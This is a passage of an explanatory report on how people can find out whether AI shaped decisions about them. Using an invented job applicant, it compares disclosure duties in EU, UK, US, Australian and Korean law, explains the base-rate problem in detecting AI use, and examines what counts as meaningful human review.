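# Finding out whether AI shaped a decision about you: disclosure rules, detection methods and the reasons for hiding AI use

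## What does it mean for AI to shape a decision, and why might the person not know?

Landlords, employers, courts, public agencies, insurers, police forces and social media platforms now use software to help make decisions about large numbers of people, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Some of this software applies a short list of rules, some is a statistical model that scores people on the data they provide, and some is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which writes text on request. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) use one definition for the AI versions, covering models that classify or score people, models that write recommendations or decisions as text, and "agentic" systems that carry out a series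 of decisions on an operator's behalf.

In this report, the affected person is the one the decision is about, such as a job applicant, borrower, patient, driver or author. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape its decisions, and the vendor is the company that builds or sells that system. A regulator is the public body that enforces the rules on deployers and vendors. AI involvement means any use of an AI system that could change a decision or its stated reasons, so a ranking or a first draft counts as well as a final yes or no.

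### One application, five degrees of AI involvement

Hiring shows the range well, partly because a regulator has recently studied it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says it did not carry out an audit. One example, in the *Key findings* chapter, is a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose that Ruth, an invented applicant, is one of the 10,000 and does not get a place.

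A fixed rule may have filtered her out. The form asks whether she has the legal right to work in the UK, she ticks "no" by mistake, and the software immediately rejects her. Recruiters call these "kill questions". The ICO does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a static rule and evaluates nothing about the candidate. This step does not have to involve AI, although people in the industry do not always make that distinction. In *AI Hiring*, an article from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), Mike Bradshaw of the HR software company Pinpoint counts rejection emails triggered by location or experience among the tasks that recruiters automate with AI.

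Alternatively, Ruth passes the kill questions and a model scores her. It compares her CV and answers with a profile of the job, using weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability, and returns a number or a colour. In a case from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the hiring manager sees each candidate's full answers and a rating of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, opens some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. If Ruth was rated red, the manager rejected her, but the score determined the outcome. UK law treats that as a solely automated decision because it had no meaningful human involvement.

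With ranking, the model puts the applicants in order and the recruiter reads from the top. How much this matters depends on how far down the recruiter reads. The ICO describes one recruiter who goes through every profile, with the candidates' answers and CVs to hand, and then decides for themselves. Ruth's application gets a proper reading from that recruiter wherever she is ranked. A recruiter who stops once the interview slots are full never reaches an applicant in four-thousandth place. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. So two people who apply for the same job can get quite different amounts of human attention, and the one who gets less is usually turned down.

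The recruiter may also read Ruth's application and then ask a chatbot to draft either the letter to her or the assessment for the hiring manager. If the chatbot drafts only the letter, it doesn't change the outcome, but it supplies some or all of the reasons Ruth is given. Drafting the assessment is more serious, because the manager then bases the decision on the chatbot's account of her.

A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, the state's information commissioner found in OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The report cited a doll as an example of the parents providing "age-appropriate toys", although the father had reportedly used it for sexual purposes. In the commissioner's view, the draft played down the danger to the child, though it did not change what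 the court or the department decided.

Finally, the system may reject Ruth without anyone seeing her application. It scores her, finds the score below a set threshold, and sends the email. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes this sequence to the public as something that may happen to them.

Nobody knows precisely how common automated rejection is. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. SHRM cites a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder in which 71% of business leaders said their organisation let AI reject candidates without human oversight. Neither company is a disinterested source, and the gap between the figures is probably partly due to wording, since a manager who uses only kill questions could truthfully answer yes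 to both. Bradshaw thinks AI that makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions is still the exception.

### What Ruth sees

The company sends Ruth the same email in every case, thanking her for her interest and telling her that it will not be taking her application further. She cannot tell from it whether the cause was a kill question, a red score, her place in a ranking, a chatbot's summary, a threshold or the judgment of a tired recruiter who read every word.

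The documents that accompany a decision seldom make AI's role clear. One employer in the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* scored every candidate's CV against the job profile, but its privacy policy mentioned only that screening "may be automated". Others referred candidates to the vendor's privacy policy, which could not describe how each employer used the tool. Candidates sometimes know that software is present, because a chatbot interview or a personality game is hard to miss, but they don't know how it assesses them. In the study *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), applicants interviewed by AI were unsure whether the system was assessing their facial expressions and eye contact, or who or what would review their answers. One of them said, "If it's all automated, that's fine but let me know."

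When people aren't told whether AI shaped a decision, they guess. The blind and low-vision job seekers in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) took very fast rejections as the work of AI, and found them demoralising for that reason. Enhancv, which sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,066 US job seekers in April 2026. In the past year, 50.5% had received at least one rejection without a word from a human, and 63.8% of those people (about a third of the whole sample) believed a machine had made the decision. Only 9.7% of the sample said an employer had ever clearly told them that AI was involved.

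People who guess from a quick rejection that AI was involved may well be right much of the time, but speed is weak evidence. A kill question, which automatically rejects applicants who give a disqualifying answer, works as quickly as any AI model, and an employer can make an automated rejection look considered by waiting a few days to send it.

### Who knows what

Even the deployer often knows only part of how AI shaped a decision. In hiring, the vendor knows which features its model uses and what data it was trained on, while the employer knows whether managers read the low scores, so neither can describe the whole decision alone. The ICO noted that many vendors did not design or market their tools to make decisions. A vendor can therefore honestly describe its product as an aid to recruiters while a customer uses it to reject people.

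The same split appears in other fields. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which studies the commercial systems that educational institutions use to spot students in difficulty, finds that the contract between vendor and institution prevents each side's knowledge from informing the other's decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that general-purpose language models add more parties, since one company may train the model, a second may run the platform and a third may use it on people, each with partial control over the result.

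Some deployers do not know that they are using AI. FBI officials told the US Justice Department's inspector general that suppliers may embed AI in their products without disclosing it. They said the bureau cannot be certain whether a product contains AI unless it receives a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, which suppliers rarely provide. Staff could therefore be using AI "unknowingly", according to the DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A medium-sized employer using off-the-shelf recruitment software is unlikely to be better able to tell than the FBI.

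*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with employees of seven US local governments, reports that vendors added AI features to products cities had already bought. Some vendors would not let the city switch these features off. Vendors did not volunteer basic information and, when staff asked for it, often claimed it was proprietary. Many tools also bypassed the purchasing department because they were free or cheap enough for an employee to buy with a government card. In some cities, the people responsible for governing AI could not see which AI tools their colleagues were using.

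Staff can also start using AI on their own. When a worker in Victoria's child protection department used ChatGPT, the department had rules on acceptable use of technology but none on such tools. Nearly 900 of its employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. Even after the department issued guidance, OVIC found that it had "almost no visibility" of how staff were using these tools. Large organisations that try to list their AI uses have the same difficulty. The US Department of Agriculture counted 82 in its 2024 inventory, but it relied on its offices to report their own, and its inspector general concluded that nobody could verify that the list was complete, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Some employees also have reasons to hide their AI use.

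Regulators start with even less information. The ICO's *Introduction* to its report explains that, to find employers worth approaching, it searched the web, looked for customers named in case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, and read privacy notices and careers pages. It then wrote to 37 employers, who were free not to answer. Most considered it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them. After hearing how they worked, the ICO judged that 16 of them probably were making such decisions. The ICO had picked the 37 because they looked like users of these tools, so the proportion can't be generalized to all employers. An employer who sincerely but mistakenly believes that a human decides will tell applicants so.

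### Three ways to find out

An affected person can learn of AI involvement by being told, by asking or forcing an answer, or by inferring it from evidence.

For a person to be told that AI shaped a decision, the deployer has to know that it uses AI, recognise that it should say so, and do so in words the person will understand. If the AI came as part of a product, disclosure may also depend on the vendor. A deployer may also prefer not to tell people. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations routinely excuse deliberate secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system, and that outsiders should not take either excuse at face value.

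People have to suspect that AI was involved before they have a reason to ask. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried a decision. The ICO did not claim to know why, though a vague notice and a polite email give a candidate little to query. Those who do ask depend on the deployer to cooperate, unless a regulator or court compels it to, and even then there is an answer only if somebody kept a record of what the system did. If a recruiter pasted Ruth's CV into a chatbot on a personal phone, the employer has no record to hand over.

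Inference doesn't require the deployer's cooperation. The evidence may be the timing of a decision, the wording of the reasons, or a pattern across many similar cases. Finding a pattern usually takes help from others, because a single rejection can't show one. The Victorian case began with inference. About a week after the worker's report went to court, a legal officer noticed deficiencies that pointed to a language model, and the department then investigated and confirmed it. The family, unlike the department, had no way to question the worker, so the signs in the text would have given them only a suspicion.

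### How often a suspicion is wrong

Any method of inference makes mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of human-made decisions that a test wrongly attributes to AI. The base rate is the share of all decisions in which AI was used.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions and uses AI in 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. A test for AI use catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 125 flagged decisions, 45, or 36%, involved no AI. A flag is therefore 64% likely to be correct, though somebody who hears that the test is wrong about only 5% of human decisions will naturally assume 95%.

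The reason is that the 900 human decisions supply so many chances for error. Write $b$ for the base rate, $f$ for the false positive rate and $t$ for the share of AI decisions that the test catches. The share of flags that are wrong is then

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + tb}$$

and it moves a great deal with $b$ even when the test stays the same. If the company had used AI in 500 of the 1,000 decisions, the test would catch 400 and wrongly flag 25, so about 6% of its flags would be wrong. With AI in only 20 decisions, it would catch 16 and wrongly flag 49, and three flags in four would be mistaken. An applicant who wants to know what a flag is worth therefore needs some idea of how widely the employer uses AI, which is close to the thing the applicant was trying to find out.

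The Victorian department faced a similar problem. After the court report came to light, the department reviewed every case that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with indicators that staff might have used ChatGPT. Estimating how many of the 100 actually involved ChatGPT requires knowing how often the same indicators appear in documents that child protection workers write unaided.

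## What must people be told, and when?

Whether and when the company has to tell Ruth about its software depends on the law where she applied. The company may owe her a general statement in its privacy policy, a pre-use notice before a tool ranks her, a label on something the AI produced, an adverse-decision notice after the rejection, or an answer if she asks. Most places require only some of these. Early disclosures tend to be vaguer than late ones, since an employer writing a privacy policy can't know how the tool will assess any particular applicant.

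Few of these laws are specifically about AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart regulate decisions made solely by automated means, so they can cover a simple scoring formula that rejects people without human involvement but may not cover a sophisticated model that advises a human. California and Colorado regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT). California's rules cover tools that replace human judgment, and Colorado's also cover tools that influence it. People therefore can't reliably tell whether AI was involved from whether they were told that a decision was automated.

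### In the privacy policy

Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to give them certain information at the time, normally through a privacy notice linked from the form. If the organisation makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, the notice must disclose this and include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 14 extends the duty to data obtained elsewhere, such as from a recruiter's database, and allows the organisation up to a month to provide the information.

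Such a notice describes a process, and an employer can write it once and leave it up for years. It need not name the tool, and it may cover the vendor only under a category of recipients, such as "recruitment software providers". If a recruiter takes a real part in each decision, Article 13 does not specifically require the employer to mention that software ranked the applicants beforehand. Recital 60 of the regulation says organisations should tell people about profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding on their own. UK employers have much the same duty. One employer in the ICO's study used the wording "may be automated", which on its own does not explain the logic or the consequences to applicants.

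Australia's rule covers more systems but requires less detail. From 10 December 2026, an organisation subject to the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy what kinds of decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests involve its computer programs, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty also applies where a program only does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, which should cover a ranking that a human then reads. A company could probably comply in a line or two, by stating that it uses software to assess job applications based on CVs and test answers. It need not disclose what the program did in any one case, or whether the program is a simple formula or a large language model. The act's examples of significant decisions concern government benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services.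 They don't include hiring, but the list is not exhaustive. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

### Before the tool is used

California's ADMT rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, require the fullest pre-use notice of any rules considered here. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the requirements in *A view from DC*. A business must present the notice prominently, at or before the point where it collects the personal information it plans to process with the ADMT. The notice must list the categories of personal information that affect the output, describe the type of output and how the business uses it, and state whether the output is the sole factor in the decision and what role a human plays. It must also explain the rights to opt out and to obtain access, state that the business may not retaliate, and describe how the business would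 decide about someone who opted out.

An applicant who reads all that knows much more than Ruth did. But the final rules dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the notice explain the tool's logic, according to the National Law Review. The rules also apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which are those that have revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

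The right to opt out is weaker in hiring than it looks. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Most vendors of résumé-ranking software would say their product fits this description. The business must name the exception it relies on, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* points out, so an applicant who cannot opt out should at least learn why.

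Colorado's pre-use notice can be much shorter. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a deployer to tell people clearly and conspicuously that it used or will use a covered ADMT in a consequential decision affecting them, and how to get more information. Consequential decisions are those about access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, and some decisions about price or pay in the same fields. A deployer complies if it keeps a prominent public notice near where people interact with it, so one sentence beside the "apply" button would probably be enough. The law has no revenue threshold, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it also covers nonprofits.

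The act also has a long list of exclusions, some of which cover AI uses that could easily change an outcome. It excludes systems that summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, provided that they produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If a language model summarised Ruth's CV and left out her best job, the company might not have to notify her, unless somebody could establish that the summary amounted to such an inference. The act also excludes the "communication of decisions", so a chatbot could write her rejection letter without anyone having to tell her.

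The act excludes content moderation, such as platforms' use of AI to take down posts, and fraud-prevention systems. The employment provisions cover work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so they probably leave out delivery drivers who are independent contractors. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as compliant. Hospitals and other organisations under the federal health privacy law need only give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", which they may include in other paperwork. They owe more detail when ADMT determines whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance.

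The rules for ordinary chatbots are less clear. A system that converses with consumers to give them information is not an ADMT if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit such use. If a recruiter ignores those terms and asks a chatbot to rank 50 CVs, the chatbot company does not intend that use, but the recruiter does. The exclusion is lost if "a person" intends the use. If that includes the recruiter, the employer owes the notice, even though it may not know about the ranking.

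Litigation could still delay the new act's start date. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law, which had not yet taken effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, might also postpone the new act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling compliance staff to prepare for 1 January.

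Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using an automated employment decision tool, and must disclose which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The city's rules let the employer post this notice on its careers page, so the ten days may have run out months before a candidate hears of the job. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rules do not require the employer to provide one.

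Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The statute leaves the timing and form of that notice to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights. An older Illinois law on video interviews is more specific. Before the interview, an employer that plans to analyse the recording with AI must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain the applicant's consent. Applicants are a little less likely to overlook a request for consent than a posted notice, because they have to respond to it.

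The EU's AI Act will eventually require notice even when AI only assists a human decision-maker. Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. Separately, deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. High-risk uses include those in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice. For applicants such as Ruth, the article sets no deadline and requires disclosure only of the system's use, so the notice might be no longer than Colorado's.

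This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. A company that buys a ranking tool in 2026 could use it indefinitely without owing applicants this notice, as long as no update counts as a significant change. Recruitment software changes constantly, so much will depend on how "significant" is interpreted.

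South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to notify users in advance when a product or service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan screening. The act distinguishes users, who receive the product or service, from affected persons, whose safety or rights it affects, and the advance notice goes to users. When an employer buys a ranking tool, the user is arguably the employer rather than the applicant. The country's Personal Information Protection Act is more useful to applicants. Since March 2024, it has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties.

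### On the decision itself

Article 50 of the AI Act, which the amendment mostly left alone, has applied since 2 August 2026. It is why many Europeans now expect AI to identify itself, but it does little for a rejected applicant. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a provider, roughly the act's word for a vendor, must design chatbots and other systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange with people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty does not cover systems that operate solely in the background, so nobody has to give Ruth this notice about a ranking tool. If an AI interviews her, she will learn that it is AI, but this duty does not require anyone to tell her whether it will also grade her answers.

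Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission's guidelines exempt short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, and outputs that only other machines will process. A score or a rank seems to fit at least one of these exemptions. The guidelines also exempt help with standard editing and some business-to-business uses. A rejection letter that a chatbot wrote from scratch ought to carry a mark, but only software can read it, and the applicant would have to suspect AI use before checking.

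Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, but the only text they must label is text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. That text needs no label if somebody with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, or if an editor has taken responsibility for it. Spell-checking doesn't count as review. The exemption hardly matters in Ruth's case, because a letter to one applicant isn't published. The article also requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to tell people that the system is operating, though they need not disclose its purpose.

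New York State requires a label on the decision itself when the decision is a price. Under its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display beside it, in capitals, the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The seller cannot reword the notice or move it to a privacy policy, so shoppers see it before they buy.

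Sellers that show the label need not disclose which data they used, whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, or what other customers pay. The act excludes insurers and financial institutions that other laws regulate, some discounts for existing subscribers, and ride-hailing fares that depend only on distance and time. "Algorithm" in this law can include a simple rule that charges more in some postcodes, so the label proves that a computer used personal data, but not that it ran anything most people would call AI. Unlike any hiring law, however, the act attaches the disclosure to the particular outcome the person is looking at.

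### After an unfavourable decision

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. A lender that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

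The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary, "length of residence" is a sufficient reason, and the lender need not add that the residence was too short. Nor does the lender have to disclose that a model made or shaped the decision. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose the credit score it used, which is usually the output of a statistical model. The borrower may learn of that model but not of a second one that the lender ran on bank transactions. These notices explain the decision fairly well, but a reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" reads the same whether it came from an underwriter or from a system with a thousand variables.

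Colorado's act closes that gap for its own residents. A creditor can use its federal notice to satisfy the state act, but only if the notice also meets the state requirements. The act suggests adding a brief statement, missing from the federal form, that a covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information or exercising the person's rights.

The same duty applies beyond credit. When a covered ADMT materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the ADMT's role in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of the person's rights. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, a reduction, or terms so much worse than other people get that they limit access to the service. The deployer may withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person that it is withholding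 something. It may also withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention or similar programmes required by law.

How informative these notices are depends on what "the role the covered ADMT played" means. "We used software to assist in evaluating your application" and "the software ranked you 4,012th of 10,000 and nobody read further than 300" both describe a role, but only the second would be of much use to Ruth. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules clarifying the disclosures by 1 January 2027, and allows those rules to set standards for describing the ADMT's role and to include examples for particular sectors. A model notice that included the applicant's rank would help applicants more than most of the statute's definitions.

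The UK has a looser version of the EU rules. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the old Article 22. The EU still permits significant solely automated decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The UK now permits them more generally, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, but requires safeguards. Under Article 22C, an organisation must give people information about such decisions "taken in relation to" them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

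The past tense suggests that a general privacy notice is not enough and that the employer must tell Ruth something about her own rejection. But the article does not set a deadline or list what the information must include, and ministers may add detail by regulation. A cautious employer would include a line about this in the rejection email, while a less cautious one would argue that the privacy notice had already covered it.

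In the EU, a company that relies on explicit consent to reject people automatically has to ask for that consent, so the people it asks know beforehand that they may be rejected this way. The GDPR doesn't impose a general duty to notify them again afterwards.

### When the person asks

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation whether it makes solely automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide what its privacy notice should already have contained, which is meaningful information about the logic of the decisions, their significance and their expected consequences. The organisation has a month to reply, and can take two more if the request is complex. In a 2025 case about a credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that information about the logic must be an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data,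 and that a formula alone is not enough. The reply may therefore be much more informative than the notice. But if the organisation considers that a human made the decision, Article 15 gives the person no specific right to be told about the ranking that the human relied on. The person can still request a copy of their personal data, which may include a score.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for that situation. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies where the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took part, and where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no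 deadline for the answer. The right exists only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first. If nobody read Ruth's application, she would rely on Article 15 of the GDPR, while an applicant whose recruiter considered the ranking before rejecting them would rely on Article 86.

It isn't clear that either of them could use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the sections of the act that classify systems as high-risk and set the duties of their deployers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 only for the postponed sections. But if the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk do not apply until December 2027, a deployer can argue that until then there is no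 high-risk system to ask about. The amendment did not reword Article 86 to settle this. The exemption for older systems would create the same uncertainty after 2027. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively.

In California, businesses have to explain a decision only if the person asks. According to Zweifel-Keegan, someone who asks can learn the specific purpose of the ADMT, how it processed their information, what output it produced about them, how the business used that output and how it plans to use it in future decisions. This includes some of the information about the system's logic that was dropped from the pre-use notice. Under the state's privacy law, businesses generally have 45 days to answer a request and can extend that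 to 90. On paper, rejected applicants get a better answer here than in any of the other places, since it includes their actual score or rank. But they have to know to ask, and the only prompt may be a notice they scrolled past when they applied.

In Colorado, the person can ask for the name of the ADMT, its version number, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer must supply these details only to the extent that the developer gave it the necessary information. The act requires developers to pass on what deployers need, but lets them withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they are withholding something. A lawyer or regulator could use the name and version number to connect one rejection to others that the same tool produced.

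The rights that come with the Colorado answer are also limited. A person can have incorrect personal data corrected, but opinions, predictions and scores are exempt. Ruth can get the entry corrected if the tool misread her three years as a site manager as three months, but not if it read her CV accurately and rated her as lacking adaptability. She can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that an employer with 10,000 applicants is likely to invoke. California's ADMT rules do not mention correction, although the state's privacy law has a separate right to it.

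### The same applicant in six places

Suppose Ruth applies for a job in January 2027, and the company ranks applicants with a tool it bought in 2026. The tool ranks her 4,000th out of 10,000. The recruiter reads from the top, fills the interview slots from the first 300, and never opens her application. For each law, assume too that the company is large enough for it to apply, that Ruth lives where it applies, and that the local regulator would agree that it covers the tool and the decision.

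| Place | Before the ranking | After the rejection, if she does nothing | If she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Privacy notice: the company makes solely automated decisions, with the logic in outline and the likely consequences | Nothing | Within one month, or three if complex: the logic, significance and consequences. She can also seek human intervention and contest the decision |
| UK | Much the same privacy notice | Information about the decision, with no fixed deadline or content | Much the same answer as in the EU. She can also make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
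| California | Pre-use notice: the data that affect the ranking, how the company uses it, the human's role, and either an opt-out or the exception that removes it | Nothing | Within 45 days, or 90 with an extension: the tool's purpose, how it processed her data, her rank and how the company used it |
| Colorado | A notice, possibly just a public posting, that the company uses a covered ADMT | Within 30 days: a description of the decision, the tool's role and her rights | The tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data. She can also correct factual errors and seek human review where commercially reasonable |
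| New York City | At least ten business days earlier, possibly on the careers page: the company will use the tool, and the qualifications it assesses | Nothing | Within 30 days, if not already on the website: the type and source of data and the retention policy |
| Australia | Privacy policy: the kinds of decision that involve computer programs and the kinds of personal information they use | Nothing | The personal information the company holds about her, with exceptions. No right to an explanation of the tool's role |

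In four of the six places, the company can send the same email Ruth received and comply with every rule in the table. Only Colorado clearly requires that, after a rejection, the company explain what the tool did, and even there one bland sentence could be enough. New York City applicants get the longest formal warning but some of the least information afterwards. California applicants get the best answer, but only if they ask for it.

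The results also depend heavily on how the recruiter works. If the recruiter had opened all 10,000 applications, understood what the ranking meant, weighed it against each CV and been free to ignore it, the EU and UK entries on automated decisions would mostly disappear, as would the whole California row. The company would still owe Ruth its notices in Colorado if the ranking had influenced the outcome, and in Australia it would still owe a line in its privacy policy. In New York City, the result would depend on how much weight the ranking carried. Ruth cannot see any of this from outside, and the company decides both whether she gets a notice and how to describe its recruiter's work.

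## How much human involvement frees a deployer from the duty to tell?

Most duties to tell people about AI depend on how far its output determined the decision, so a deployer may be able to avoid many of them by having a person sign off at the end. That person may weigh every application or may approve the AI's output without reviewing it. Legislators, regulators and courts have written several tests to distinguish real review from a formality, and the same recruiter can pass one test and fail another.

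Suppose the company's tool scores all 10,000 applications and recommends interviewing 1,000 people and rejecting the other 9,000, including Ruth. A recruiter opens every file, sees the score first, spends an average of eight seconds on the file, and confirms the recommendation 98% of the time. The work takes about 22 hours. A rival company uses the same tool, but its recruiter spends three minutes on each file, reads the CV and the answers, and is free to disagree with the score. That takes 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Either company could truthfully tell Ruth that a member of staff had reviewed her application.

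### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU and UK

Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement, not just a token review, for a decision to fall outside the article, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Otherwise, a company could avoid the article by having an employee click to approve each decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

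Eight seconds is enough to see a score and perhaps a current job title. Recruiters have always skimmed CVs, but a recruiter who skims without a score at least has to form an opinion. A regulator would probably treat most of the 9,800 confirmed outcomes as solely automated. The 200 cases in which the recruiter overruled the tool are different, because a human plainly changed the result. The law applies to each decision separately, so an applicant whose file caught the recruiter's attention may have no right to be told about the software, while the next applicant does. The decisions of the recruiter who takes three minutes would almost certainly fall outside Article 22.

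The UK has put a similar test into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO has already refused to count a manager's glance at red-rated candidates, so the recruiter's eight-second review would probably fail the test too.

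### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one company produces the score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

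If that were right, she might have got no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the agency in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

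The ruling weakens the argument that a human stood between the software and the outcome. A recruiter who confirms 98% of recommendations in eight seconds each seems to be drawing strongly on them. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each and also agrees with 98% of the scores is harder to judge, because the results look the same from outside even though this recruiter may have relied on the CVs throughout.

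It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to hiring. SCHUFA decides for itself how to use people's data, while a recruitment vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions, so the employer would probably owe the explanation. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### Replacing a human, or influencing one

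California's rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it alongside other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result. A business that fails on any of these points must give the notices.

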